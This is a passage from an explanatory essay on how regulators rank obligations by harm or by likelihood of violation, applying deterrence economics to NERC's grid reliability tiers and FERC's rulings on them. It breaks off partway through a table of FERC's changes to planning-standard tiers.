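# Ranking regulatory obligations by severity of harm or by likelihood of violation

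## What a risk tier measures and what it is used for

Many regulators give each obligation a rank, called a risk tier, before anyone has violated it. The tiers usually have labels like lower, medium and high, and they affect how large a fine a violation brings, how hard inspectors look for violations, or both. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the reliability standards for the continent's power grid, assigns a tier to each requirement in those standards.

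Suppose a plant stores a toxic liquid in a pressurised tank near a town. The operator must send the regulator an inventory of its chemicals by 1 March each year and keep the tank's relief valve in working order. Operators often miss the filing deadline, which causes almost no harm. They rarely neglect the valve, but if it sticks, the tank can burst. A regulator that sorts obligations into two tiers has to decide which of these goes in the upper one. Ranking by how often operators break the rule puts the filing there, while ranking by possible harm puts the valve there.

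Most people would pick the valve without much thought, and the economics of deterrence largely supports that choice when regulators use the tier to set fines. The choice is harder to justify when they also use the tier to decide where to send inspectors, because then it matters how often firms break a rule.

### Five quantities behind the word "risk"

The violation likelihood, v, is the chance that a regulated party breaks the obligation in a given period, such as a year. The likelihood of harm given a violation, h, is the chance that a violation leads to harm. Consequence severity, H, is how large that harm is. The two likelihoods are easy to confuse. Two officials can agree that a duty is "high likelihood" while one means v and the other means h. These can be very different, as with the chemical inventory, where v is high and h is tiny.

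The degree of breach is how far a party fell short. An operator who owes twelve monthly valve tests breaks the rule by doing eleven or by doing none. Nobody knows the degree until a violation has happened, so it cannot be part of a rank that the regulator fixes beforehand. But it changes h for that violation, so the tier has to assume some degree. A regulator can consistently set the tier by assuming complete failure and later reduce the fine for a small shortfall. But if it sets the tier by assuming the typical breach, which is small, and later reduces the fine because the breach was small, it counts the same fact twice.

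The last quantity is the chance of detection, p, which is the probability that the regulator finds the violation and successfully penalizes it. It does not affect how dangerous a violation is, but it greatly affects the fine.

The discussion so far concerns the ranking of obligations, but regulators also rank products and firms. A food authority might reasonably rank soft cheese as riskier than crackers, and that ranking mostly determines which duties apply. It might also rank one dairy as riskier than another because of its record, which helps it choose whom to visit. Ranking the duty to pasteurise at the right temperature above the duty to print the address on the label is a ranking of obligations. The distinction matters for v in particular, because the violation likelihood of a duty is an average over firms that may differ enormously. A good dairy and a bad one have the same label duty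 but very different likelihoods of violating it.

### Three invented duties

The following made-up numbers show how the choice of measure changes the order. Duty A is a routine filing. Duty B is a critical protection, such as the relief valve. Duty C is a supporting check, such as a second person's review of the valve test records. Firms skip this check fairly often, but skipping it leads to disaster only if something else has also gone wrong.

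| | Duty A: routine filing | Duty B: critical protection | Duty C: supporting check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation likelihood (v) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm given a violation (h) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Consequence severity (H) | $1 million | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| h × H | $10,000 | $100 million | $5 million |
| v × h × H | $3,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

Ranking by v gives the order A, C, B, which puts the critical protection last. Ranking by H puts B and C level, far above A. The expected harm from one violation is h × H, which is highest for B, a twentieth as large for C, and far lower for A. Multiplying this by v gives the expected annual harm per firm from violations of the duty, counting the majority of firms that comply. B and C tie on this measure because firms violate C twenty times as often as B, but each violation of C causes a twentieth of the expected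 harm.

Both products can properly be called "risk", which causes much of the confusion, but they suit different decisions. A regulator asking which duty will account for more damage across an industry next year should rank B and C equally. A regulator responding to a single violation should treat them differently, because the firm that let its protection lapse created $100 million of expected harm and the firm that skipped the check created $5 million. It is hard to see why the second firm should pay as much as the first just because many other firms also skip the check.

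Severity alone is the crudest of the measures because it ignores that C almost never leads to harm. But it is practical when h is hard to estimate, as it is for rare disasters. A regulator with no usable figure for h can often still say whether the worst outcome is a late report or a burst tank.

### Why violation likelihood drops out of the fine

The idea that a fine should depend on the harm and the chance of getting caught goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Becker (1974) gave it its modern form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 that treats offenders as people weighing benefits against costs. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) sets out the simplest version.

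Take a firm that would save some amount g by breaking a rule: the wages of the person who does the check, or the price of a new valve. If it breaks the rule it pays a fine f with probability p, so on average the violation costs it p × f. A firm that cares only about averages (economists call it risk-neutral) will break the rule whenever g is larger than p × f. Society, counting the firm's saving as a real saving, loses from the violation whenever g is smaller than the expected harm, h × H. The regulator can make the two calculations coincide by setting p × f equal to h × H, which gives

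f = h × H / p.

If inspectors catch half of all violations (p = 0.5), the fines are $20,000 for Duty A, $200 million for Duty B and $10 million for Duty C. B's fine is twenty times C's, although violations of the two duties cause the same total harm in a year.

The formula does not include the violation likelihood, v. In this model, v is a result of the fine. Once the regulator has set the fine, v is the share of firms whose saving exceeds p × f. Including v in the formula would make the tier depend on its own effects. Suppose the regulator ranks by v × h × H, puts Duty C in a high tier, and fines violations so heavily that v falls from 0.20 to 0.02. The measure drops from $1 million to $100,000, even though the expected harm from one violation is still $5 million. Duty C then moves down a tier, the fine shrinks, and firms go back to skipping the check.

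There is an exception when the harm from each further violation grows with the number of violations, as Becker allowed. The formula treats that harm as fixed. If it grows, a lapse does more damage when many other firms have also lapsed, perhaps because each was relying on the others as a backstop. The right figure for h × H then depends on how common violations are, so v affects the fine, but only by changing the harm. A duty that firms break often gets no higher fine for that reason if each breach is as harmless as the last.

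A fine of this kind penalises the violation whether or not harm follows. The regulator could instead wait and charge for the harm if it occurs. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and would do $10 million of damage. An owner who is sure to pay will be equally deterred by a charge of $1 million for using the tank or $10 million if it ruptures. Waiting means nobody needs to estimate h, but the owner may be able to pay $1 million and not $10 million. Under Duty B, a firm with $300 million in assets can pay a $200 million fine for letting the protection lapse, but it cannot pay for a $5 billion disaster. It can lose at most $300 million, with a 2% chance of losing it, so the threat of paying afterwards deters it only as much as a certain charge of about $6 million would, although the expected harm is $100 million. Regulators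 therefore most need to penalise the violation itself when the possible harm is a rare catastrophe, which is also when h is hardest to estimate.

### Where violation likelihood does belong

Suppose that an inspector who finds a violation also gets it corrected before any harm occurs. A thousand inspections for Duty A would find 300 missing filings and avoid $10,000 of harm for each, or $3 million in total. A thousand for Duty B would find only ten lapses but avoid $100 million for each, and a thousand for Duty C would find 200 skipped checks and avoid $5 million for each, so both would avoid $1 billion. That is $3,000 per visit for A and $1 million for B and C, as in the v × h × H row of the table. For inspections, then, the tie between B and C is correct. If a visit costs $5,000, checking for the filing costs more than the harm it avoids, even though 30% of firms neglect it, and would pay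 for itself only if more than half did.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, argued for something close to this. He wanted an enforcement agency to minimise the sum of the damage from violations and the cost of enforcement. He thought an agency with this goal would pursue "the frequent violator and the violator who does much damage" instead of many easy cases that make its record look good. His example of an agency pursuing easy cases was the US Federal Trade Commission, which policed fur and textile labels. In fiscal 1966 it inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead, or about $6,000 a case, and had no way of telling whether this was too much enforcement or too little. Stigler was writing about firms that violate frequently, so applying his point to duties that are frequently violated extends his argument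 slightly.

The calculation also has to account for deterrence, since the presence of inspectors keeps some firms from committing violations. The current value of v is a poor guide to this effect, which depends on how much v would change if the regulator inspected more or less. A duty can have a v of 0.01 because hardly anyone is tempted to break it, in which case inspectors can safely go elsewhere, or because monthly inspections keep violations down. Stigler applied this reasoning to the US Secret Service, which reported that counterfeit money had cost the public about $1.66 million in fiscal 1967 and which spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing it. Whether that spending was excessive depends on whether another dollar of enforcement, net of the fines it brings in, would prevent another dollar of counterfeiting, which cannot be determined from those totals.

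A single tier used for both purposes therefore has to compromise. If it follows h × H, fines will be in the right order, but too few inspectors will be sent to duties like C. If it follows v × h × H, inspections will be allocated reasonably well, but a firm's fine will depend partly on how often other firms violate the same duty. The obvious solution is to base the tier on h × H and account for v separately when planning inspections.

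### Fines that the firm cannot or need not pay

The formula works only if the regulator can charge h × H / p. Often it cannot, because a statute caps the fine or the firm does not have the money. The best available fine is then the maximum, as Polinsky and Shavell note, and it deters too little.

Suppose the law in the invented example caps fines at $10 million per violation. The fines for Duty A ($20,000) and Duty C ($10 million) stay the same, but the fine for Duty B, the most dangerous duty to neglect and the one the top tier exists for, falls from $200 million to $10 million. Duties B and C now carry the same fine, and a firm that neglects the critical protection in Duty B faces an expected fine of $5 million for creating $100 million of expected harm. Better detection would not fix this, because even if inspectors caught every lapse, the fine would still be a tenth of the harm.

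Maximum legal penalties need not follow harm. Stigler listed the maximum penalties in US economic statutes and found that a barge operator could owe ten times as much as a trucker for essentially the same offence of cutting freight rates. Polinsky and Shavell describe fines for corporate health and safety violations as frequently minuscule next to the company's assets. They also cite a 1989 study that put monetary sanctions on corporations at 33% of the harm on average. That figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the real shortfall was probably smaller.

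*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines how a party's assets limit the effect of liability. A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as it would one of $30,000, since it loses $30,000 either way. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage when it should not, and may spend too little on safety if it does build. In Shavell's model, when injurers must pay for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. The problem is milder if an injurer pays only when it has fallen below a required standard of care, because it can then avoid liability by meeting the standard. This is a point in favour of definite duties with penalties attached, because a firm can be certain of avoiding the fine by complying. A fine well below the harm may therefore be enough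 if compliance is cheap.

Each remedy Shavell discusses has a drawback. Compulsory liability insurance makes the firm pay for the expected harm through its premiums, and works well if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer cannot, a fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which at least stands to lose its own assets. A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms that could have paid for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Making a parent company or other related party liable helps to the extent that that party has money at stake and can control the firm. Criminal penalties can deter people whom fines do not, but they place a heavy burden on society. Direct safety regulation requires the precaution as a condition of engaging in the activity. Its success depends on the regulator's ability to devise the right rule.

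A top tier therefore needs to carry more than a bigger fine. Where h × H / p is far above anything the firm can or must pay, it makes no difference which of the upper tiers a duty is in unless the higher tier also brings more frequent inspection, an order to stop operating, or personal liability for managers.

### Temptation

Some duties are more burdensome to firms than others, and it seems natural for a regulator to set higher fines where firms are more tempted to violate. Suppose a firm saves $2 million by skipping the supporting check (Duty C) and $400,000 by neglecting the critical protection (Duty B). If p is 0.5, the fine must exceed $4 million for Duty C and $800,000 for Duty B to make a violation unprofitable. Ranking the duties by temptation therefore puts C above B, the reverse of their order by expected harm.

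In the simple model this does not matter, since the harm-based fines of $10 million and $200 million are well above both thresholds. It matters for duties like A. If preparing the filing costs $30,000 in staff time, a firm facing an expected fine of $10,000 will not prepare it, which is acceptable in the model because the filing costs more than it is worth. A regulator who wants the filing anyway has to set the fine above $60,000. A high v here suggests that the fine is too low to secure compliance, that the duty costs more than the harm it prevents, or that somebody has underestimated that harm. For example, a missing inventory may look trivial until firefighters need it.

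The underlying disagreement is about whether a violator's gain should count as a benefit. Becker counted it. Stigler thought this absurd for murder or arson, and he was surely right about those. His objection is weaker for regulatory duties, where the gain is usually a saved compliance cost. Stigler himself held that compliance costs should be counted where guilt is an inappropriate notion, as it often is in economic regulation. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, showed that "charge the damage done" and "charge enough to deter" are both special cases of a more general rule, under which the punishment should equal the net cost of changing the punishment by just enough to produce one more offence. The result can be higher or lower than the damage.

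### Costly enforcement

A firm that breaks a rule causes harm and also the cost of the investigators, lawyers and hearings needed to fine it. If each fine costs the regulator an amount k to impose, Polinsky and Shavell show that the right fine becomes h × H / p + k. With k at $50,000, Duty A's fine more than triples, from $20,000 to $70,000, while those for B and C rise by only a small proportion, and the order of the three stays the same. The fine should include only enforcement costs that grow with the number of violators. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, found that the fixed costs of running an agency have no direct effect on the best fine, though they do affect how much detection is worth paying for.

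If the regulator can choose p as well as the fine, the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral firms is to set every fine at the maximum and catch fewer violators, because detection costs money and a higher fine costs almost nothing. If the most that any firm could pay were $200 million, all three duties would carry that fine. To keep the expected fine equal to the expected harm, the regulator would need to catch half of the violations of Duty B, one in forty of Duty C and one in twenty thousand of Duty A. The ranking would then affect only the inspection plan, since every duty would carry the same penalty.

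No regulator behaves like this, and there are two decent reasons for it. First, firms and people dislike gambles, so even a tiny chance of a ruinous fine is a burden in itself. Second, one inspection usually covers many duties, much as a police officer by the road sees litterers as well as speeders. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement. The regulator cannot then lower p for the filing without lowering it for the valve, and p has to be high enough for the valve, so the fine for the filing can stay small. Graded fines make most sense under this condition, which the example assumed by giving all three duties a p of 0.5. Where detection differs, the gap between fines can close. If inspectors caught only one in forty skipped checks, C's fine would be $200 million, the same as B's.

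### A reason not to do worse

A firm that has decided to break one rule can still choose what else to break. Stigler's classic example is a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. The remedy, which economists call marginal deterrence, is to keep the expected penalty for the worse act above the expected penalty for the lesser one, so that those who offend anyway have a reason to choose the lesser act.

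Under the $10 million cap in the earlier example, duties B and C carry the same fine, so the fines give a firm that must cut one of them to meet a budget no reason to choose one over the other. The regulator cannot raise B's fine, so it can restore the difference only by lowering C's, perhaps to $2 million. The firm then has a reason to keep the protection that B requires, but the expected fine for skipping C's check is only $1 million, while the expected harm is $5 million, so more firms will skip it. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this conflict, which no formula resolves.

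How steeply penalties should rise with harm depends again on how inspectors work. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that penalties may need to rise more with harm when offenders can choose among several acts than when each faces only one. This result assumes that the chance of getting caught is the same for every act. If the regulator can direct its effort at each act separately, the best penalties are equal, and the regulator instead varies how hard it looks for each act.

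The same reasoning applies within a single duty. An operator who has missed one valve test should still have something to lose by missing the next eleven. That incentive comes from a scale for the degree of breach, because the tier is the same whether the operator misses one test or all twelve.

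## The first violation tiers for the North American power grid

NERC's tiers, called Violation Risk Factors, come close to ranking duties by h × H, the expected harm from one violation. But the tiers are defined in words, and the definitions of High and Medium overlap, so a violation that could black out a region but probably would not fits both. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, tiers and penalties, overruled NERC on such cases in 2007 and 2016.

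### From a blackout to mandatory rules

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the power went out across parts of eight US states and Ontario, in an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. These figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which followed a joint inquiry that the two countries' leaders ordered the day after the blackout.

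The failures that led to the blackout began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its computers started failing at 2:14 pm, and its control-room alarms did not work properly. Between 3:05 and 3:57 it lost three high-voltage lines that had touched trees. The US Energy Department's *blackout remarks* describe "a number of relatively small problems" that combined into a very big one. FirstEnergy might have prevented the wider failure by cutting off some demand around Cleveland and Akron. At 4:06 the failures began to spread out of control, and within seven minutes they had spread from Akron across much of the northeastern United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

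NERC already had reliability rules, but they were voluntary. Companies ignored many of them, and NERC could not penalise anyone, according to NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS*. The Task Force's first demand was that governments make compliance mandatory, with substantial penalties. The US enacted such a law on 8 August 2005, according to FERC's Order No. 705. FERC certified NERC as the enforcing body in July 2006 and approved its first 83 standards, which became binding on companies in June 2007.

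The Task Force also drew lessons from seven earlier major blackouts, and its list of recurring weaknesses was later used to assess the tiers. FERC counted twelve areas in that list, including emergency operations, vegetation management, operator training, protection systems, operators' tools and their backups, voltage control, system modelling and data exchange, communications, and the rating of equipment. NERC's own investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, has a shorter list of factors common to large blackouts. Besides tree contacts, it includes operators who could not see what was happening on the system, operation outside known safe limits, ineffective communications, poor emergency training, and too little reactive power, which holds voltage up.

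### The industry votes on its own tiers

NERC's board originally wanted a ranking so that it and the public could tell serious violations from trivial ones. According to NERC's *Notice of Additional Amendment to Application* (2007), two of its committees agreed on a set of definitions in October 2005, and in April 2006 NERC proposed using the tiers to set fines. In January 2007 FERC noticed that NERC's documents contained two rather different sets of descriptions and told NERC to settle on one.

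NERC surveyed the industry twice about which tier each requirement should get. In October 2006 it put the whole table to a ballot of its stakeholders, and 54% of the weighted vote was in favour, short of the two-thirds needed. NERC then divided the requirements into families of related standards and held a separate ballot on each. Every family had passed by March 2007, though the personnel rules passed narrowly, with 70%.

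The industry voted on a ranking that would help determine its own fines, which is a reason to suspect that some tiers were set too low, although the voters also knew the equipment better than anyone at FERC did.

### The three definitions

Each definition has one clause for ordinary operating duties and another for planning duties, which companies carry out long before any emergency. The definitions refer to instability, in which voltages or generators cannot hold steady; separation, in which the network breaks into disconnected pieces; and cascades, in which a failure spreads in sequence and cannot be contained.

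| Tier | Operating duties | Planning duties, assuming the emergency or abnormal conditions they prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| High | A violation "could directly cause or contribute to" instability, separation or a cascade, or could put the system at an "unacceptable risk" of one | The same, or a violation could hinder the return to normal |
| Medium | A violation could directly affect the system's electrical state or capability, or operators' ability to monitor and control it, but "is unlikely to lead to" instability, separation or a cascade | The same, with the ability to restore the system added, and a violation is also unlikely to hinder the return to normal |
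| Lower | The duty is administrative, and nobody would expect a violation to affect the system's state or capability, or its monitoring and control | The same, with the ability to restore the system added |

NERC has made few changes to the text since then. Its later criteria sheet, *Violation Risk Factors*, adds the word "adversely" in a few places, and a drafting team was still working from the same text in June 2025.

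All three definitions apply once a company has violated a requirement, so the likelihood of violation, v, plays no part in them. NERC tried to bring v back in, but FERC refused. One requirement was that power plants, lines and customers' demand fall within the metered boundaries of some operator's area. NERC put it in the Lower tier partly because a violation was unlikely, since it could happen only if two neighbouring operators metered at different points. In its *Order on Compliance Filing* (2007), FERC replied that a tier represents the risk that a violation presents, "not the potential of the Requirement to be violated", and moved the requirement to Medium. FERC gave the same answer when NERC argued that routine practice already met a requirement about a setting that operators use to correct the grid's frequency. These rulings agree with the economics of fines, where v drops out of the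 formula.

The tier definitions also leave out the degree of breach. NERC measures that separately, on a scale called the Violation Severity Level, and sets the starting range for a fine using a table that combines the tier with the severity level. NERC argued for a Lower tier on the grounds that some operators had good reasons to switch off automatic control of their generators for a short time. FERC said this belonged on the severity scale because it concerns how badly one operator fell short on one occasion.

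The tiers account for consequence severity, H, only through a list of outcomes, so a cascade that darkens one city counts the same as one that darkens eight states. The planning clause usefully makes h, the likelihood of harm given a violation, conditional on an emergency, so nobody can put a planning duty in a lower tier by pointing out that emergencies are rare.

### "Could" and "unlikely"

The High definition opens with the cause-or-contribute test, which places an obligation in the high tier if violating it could directly cause a cascade or contribute to one. Medium requires that a violation be "unlikely" to lead to a cascade, so h must be low. Many violations satisfy both conditions, because "could" sets no minimum for h.

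If the $5 billion disaster in the previous section's invented example is a blackout, neglecting the critical protection (Duty B) leads to it 2% of the time and skipping the supporting check (Duty C) 0.1% of the time. Both violations could contribute to a cascade, so both duties qualify as High. Both violations are also unlikely to lead to one, so the duties also qualify as Medium, provided that the violations affect the system or its control in the way Medium requires. Large cascades are so rare that almost any single violation is unlikely to produce one. Reading "unlikely" literally would leave NERC with hardly any duties in the High tier, while reading "could" literally would allow it to put most of the rulebook there.

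The word "contribute" widens the High tier further. The 2003 blackout needed overgrown trees, broken alarms and poor communication together, so each contributed to it. It is unclear whether "directly" applies to "contribute" as well as to "cause". If it does, a missing procedure several steps away from the control room might fall outside the High tier.

The phrase "unacceptable risk" could settle these cases. A small chance of an enormous blackout can be unacceptable, and on that reading the High tier would follow h × H, but NERC never attached a number to the phrase. In the June 2025 draft, *Violation Risk Factor and Violation Severity Level Justifications*, a team proposed tiers for a standard on the physical security of substations. It proposed High for the duty to identify the substations that the standard covers and Medium for the duty to identify other substations within 1,500 feet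 of them. In each case, the reason it gave was the definition of the tier, repeated almost word for word. It did not explain there how it decided that violating the second duty was unlikely to lead to a cascade but violating the first was not.

### FERC's five guidelines

FERC's *Order on Violation Risk Factors*, issued on 18 May 2007, approved over 700 tiers. It ordered NERC to change 28 within 15 days, and provisionally accepted about 75 more but required NERC to justify them within 60 days. The 28 changes raised thirteen requirements from Lower to Medium, twelve from Medium to High, and three from Lower to High.

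FERC used five guidelines to assess the tiers and did not estimate a probability for any of these requirements. Only the first and fourth guidelines check a tier against something besides other tiers and the wording of the requirement.

The first guideline was consistency with the official blackout report. NERC had put the duty to maintain adequate and reliable telecommunications (COM-001) in the Medium tier, for violations unlikely to lead to a cascade. FERC raised it to High because the Task Force had found ineffective communications in the 2003 blackout and in earlier ones.

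This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tier depends on how often poor communications lead to a blackout. A study of blackouts can't measure that, since it leaves out the occasions when communications were poor and no blackout followed. Suppose poor communications contributed to all eight blackouts and also occurred on 8,000 days without a blackout. Then h is about one in a thousand, and NERC was right that a cascade was unlikely. FERC may still have been right about the tier, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion blackout is $5 million of expected harm. But that argument relies on the size of the harm rather than its likelihood, and the Medium definition doesn't allow for it.

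The second guideline required the tiers within a standard to be consistent with each other. A balancing authority, the operator that keeps generation and demand matched in its area, must have reserves ready in case a large power plant fails. NERC rated that duty High but gave a Lower rating to a sub-requirement (BAL-002 R1.1) that let the operator meet it by joining a group that shares reserves and takes on the same responsibilities. FERC raised the sub-requirement to High because the danger of having no reserves is the same whoever was supposed to hold them.

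The third guideline, consistency between standards with similar aims, accounted for 18 of the 28 changes. For example, companies must supply data for computer models of the grid in a steady state (MOD-010) and of its response to disturbances (MOD-012). NERC had rated the steady-state data Lower and the disturbance data Medium. FERC raised the steady-state data to Medium because it saw no difference in how much each model's accuracy depended on its data, and because operators and planners base decisions on both models.

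FERC raised the standard to Medium, rather than lowering the tier for disturbance data, because the blackout report had recommended improving models and data exchange. Either change would have made the tiers consistent. FERC then used that standard as the benchmark for eight more requirements in three other standards, including a duty to report the previous year's hourly demand. This method is quick and makes the tiers predictable, but any error in the benchmark spreads to every requirement FERC compares with it.

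The fourth guideline was to check whether a tier matched NERC's own definition. The grid runs at 60 hertz, and its frequency drifts when generation and demand do not match. BAL-001 requires each balancing authority to keep a 12-month rolling average of its imbalance within a limit, and to stay within another limit for at least 90% of the ten-minute periods in a month. NERC rated both requirements Lower, the tier for administrative duties. FERC thought Medium was more suitable and asked for an explanation.

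NERC replied that by the time a yearly average shows a violation, the operator may have been performing well for months, so the violation has no immediate effect on the grid. It agreed that the measure was important but said that importance was different from risk. FERC disagreed, reasoning that an operator can keep its average within the limit only by correcting imbalances as they arise, and that one that fails has, on average, put the system at risk over the same twelve months. FERC's argument was stronger, because a year of poor balancing endangers the grid and the average is only a way of measuring it. Both requirements were moved to the Medium tier.

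The fifth guideline covered requirements that mix an important duty with a less important one, typically an action with its paperwork, and FERC did not want the paperwork to lower the tier. TOP-006 requires companies to give operating staff technical information about protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when they sense a fault. It also requires them to have weather forecasts and past demand patterns available to predict demand. NERC rated both requirements Lower. FERC accepted that providing information is administrative, but said its purpose is to let operators know the state of the system and predict demand.

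NERC defended the Lower tier for the relay information by arguing that the phrase "appropriate technical information" was ambiguous. FERC answered that ambiguity matters in deciding whether a company has broken the rule but doesn't affect how dangerous a violation would be, and it moved both requirements to Medium. A company that briefed its staff properly but lost the record now starts from the same tier as one that never briefed them, and only the severity scale or an enforcer's discretion can separate the two cases. Splitting each mixed requirement in two would be cleaner but would require rewriting the standard.

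### Who may change a tier

The City of Santa Clara, California, asked FERC to reconsider the May order. It wanted any change to a tier to go through NERC's process for developing standards, which involves drafting teams and ballots. FERC refused in August 2007. It reasoned that a tier is not part of the standard and only helps keep penalties in proportion to risk, so changing a tier does not alter what a company has to do. FERC could therefore order changes without another industry vote.

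In November, FERC ruled on the 74 tiers it had sent back, keeping 43 and raising another 31. NERC agreed that 13 of these should be reconsidered but wanted to use its own process, which FERC thought was too slow. Over the year, FERC raised 59 tiers and lowered none.

NERC's explanations for the rest often had little to do with harm. It said that some requirements overlapped with others, that companies could meet some in different ways, and that some needed better drafting. FERC told NERC to fix those problems in the standards. If a requirement gets a low tier because it is badly written, the tier no longer indicates how much harm a violation could cause.

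### The cogeneration companies' objection

The only critical comments that FERC discussed in its May order came from two groups of California cogeneration companies. Their members run plants that make steam for industry and produce electricity as a by-product. These plants have few staff, run to suit the factories that take their steam, and rely on the local utility to manage the grid. The groups argued that when one of these plants breaks a reliability rule, it endangers the grid less than an ordinary power company would, and that the tiers should reflect this. They also complained that the lowest starting penalty, $1,000 per violation per day, was excessive for an insignificant filing error.

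FERC replied that a plant's size and role matter when NERC decides whom to register. Once NERC has registered a plant, it has already decided that the grid needs that plant to follow the rules, and FERC saw no reason to treat it differently from other generators. For filing errors, FERC pointed to the Lower tier, which exists for administrative duties, and to enforcers' discretion to set a penalty at or below the bottom of the range for an "inconsequential first violation". It had also told enforcers to concentrate on the most serious violations until the end of 2007.

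The groups were asking NERC to rank firms, and the tiers rank obligations, so FERC was right to keep the two apart. But the groups' underlying point still holds, because the same lapse has a smaller h at a small plant than at a large one. Registration is a yes-or-no decision, so a plant that only just qualifies gets the same tier as the biggest generator in the region, and any allowance for its size has to come later, when the penalty is set. On trivial filings, FERC was relying on enforcers to be lenient, which is less certain protection than a rule.

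### Real-time data in 2016

NERC and FERC had the same argument nine years later over two new standards. These required grid operators to have a procedure for handling poor-quality data in the real-time feeds they use to monitor the system and assess its condition. NERC proposed the Medium tier. It conceded that a violation could directly affect operators' ability to monitor and control the grid but said a violation was unlikely to lead to a cascade. This reasoning matches the definition of Medium almost exactly.

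FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016) rejected a Medium rating for the new duties on data quality and required High. FERC quoted the part of the High definition about placing the system at an unacceptable risk. It also cited the report on the 2003 blackout, which had named a lack of effective real-time diagnostic support as one of four groups of causes and had called for attention to the integrity of operators' data. FERC did not discuss how often bad data leads to trouble. NERC had also compared the new duties to several rated Medium, including one to tell neighbours when monitoring tools are out of service. FERC responded that those duties concerned documentation or notification, whereas the new ones concerned the quality of the data that operators act on.

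FERC also argued that a lower tier for data quality would be "incongruous", because the duties to monitor and assess the system were already rated High and monitoring depends on the quality of its data. NERC filed the change in November 2016, and FERC's Office of Electric Reliability approved it by letter the next month, after receiving no comments or protests.

The consistency argument supports a weaker conclusion than FERC drew from it. An operator that stops monitoring is blind, but one with no procedure for handling bad data may still have good data on most days. The second violation can therefore have a much smaller h even though the worst outcome is the same. Duties B and C differ in this way. FERC could reply that FirstEnergy's operators did not know in 2003 that their alarms had failed, and that an operator with bad data and no way to notice it is as blind as one with no data. That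 reply is strong when a company has no procedure at all, but weaker when its procedure has a gap.

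## Planning and communication duties that can contribute to a blackout

FERC and the industry soon had a harder version of the same argument, about work that planners and coordinators do long before any emergency. NERC had filed 72 tiers for three new standards on how much power the grid can safely carry. FERC approved 63 and explained why it changed the other nine in *Facilities Design, Connections and Maintenance Reliability Standards* (2008), usually called Order No. 705, which it issued in December 2007 and published the following month.

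### What an operating limit does

Suppose two parallel lines feed a city, and each can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). The most they can safely carry together is 1,000 MW, because if one fails, its power shifts to the other. If they were carrying 1,600 MW, the remaining line would overload and disconnect too. This 1,000 MW maximum is a system operating limit. Real limits also protect voltage and stability, so some are in volts or hertz instead of megawatts.

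Some of these limits guard against much worse outcomes than others. Exceeding an interconnection reliability operating limit could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or a cascade, and operators have at most 30 minutes to get back under it. Exceeding an ordinary limit may only damage some equipment.

The standard FAC-010-1 requires planning authorities to document a method for setting limits when planning the grid years ahead. FAC-011-1 requires the same of reliability coordinators, who oversee a wide area of the grid in real time. FAC-014-1 requires both groups, among others, to use these methods to set limits, and to send the limits to whoever needs them.

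Suppose a planner's method for the two lines omits the test for losing one of them and so sets the limit at 2,000 MW. For this to cause a blackout, the error has to go unnoticed in every later review, operators have to rely on the limit, the flow has to rise above 1,000 MW, and a line has to fail. Each condition lowers h, the likelihood of harm given a violation. But if the first three are met, operators who see a flow of 1,600 MW will think they have 400 MW to spare.

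### The case for lower tiers

Progress Energy, a utility, argued that a planning violation could not be high risk because it posed no imminent danger. The utility considered it "highly unlikely" that a wrong forecast or assumption early on would cause trouble in operation, because planners keep updating their forecasts and review and audit their plans over several years.

It also raised the concern that a tier set too high would draw staff and money away from other duties, because companies take a tier as a sign of how much effort a duty deserves. Planners who feared a large fine might also choose overcautious assumptions, which would leave the grid with less capacity for moving power between regions.

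NERC argued that the main requirement of FAC-010-1, R2, only listed topics that the method must include. It said R2 did not require anyone to analyse anything, and that the duty to follow the method was in FAC-014-1. NERC accepted that a violation might eventually weaken operators' ability to monitor, control or restore the system, but it thought a cascade unlikely and wanted a single Medium tier for R2 and everything under it. For the operations standard, FAC-011-1, NERC agreed that R2 deserved consideration for High, because operating to a wrong real-time limit could lead directly to a cascade.

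Ameren, another utility, called the duties administrative. It pointed out that FERC had already approved Lower and Medium tiers for two standards on how companies rate individual equipment (FAC-008-1 and FAC-009-1), and said that limits should be treated the same way. Midwest ISO, a regional grid operator, wanted FERC to reject the planning standard. It saw no reason to believe that real flows would ever reach limits calculated five to ten years ahead. If Midwest ISO was right, h would be very small.

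### What FERC decided

FERC answered Progress Energy's broadest claim by quoting NERC's definition of High, which includes a clause on planning duties. A planning duty can therefore be rated High, but the definition doesn't settle whether these particular duties should be.

FERC argued that planning determines how safely the grid runs later. Planners model the grid, test the model against equipment failures, and choose remedies early enough to put them into service. FERC concluded that a planning violation carries the same potential risk as an operating one. It also cited the report on the 2003 blackout, which found that FirstEnergy had violated a planning standard and would not have set its minimum acceptable voltage at 90% if it had adequately studied voltage stability.

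FERC partly accepted NERC's point about lists of topics and divided R2 accordingly. The table shows its ten changes and the two sub-lists it left unchanged.

| Requirement | What it covers | NERC's tier | FERC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAC-010-1 R2 | Introduces the tests below, for planning | Lower | No tier |
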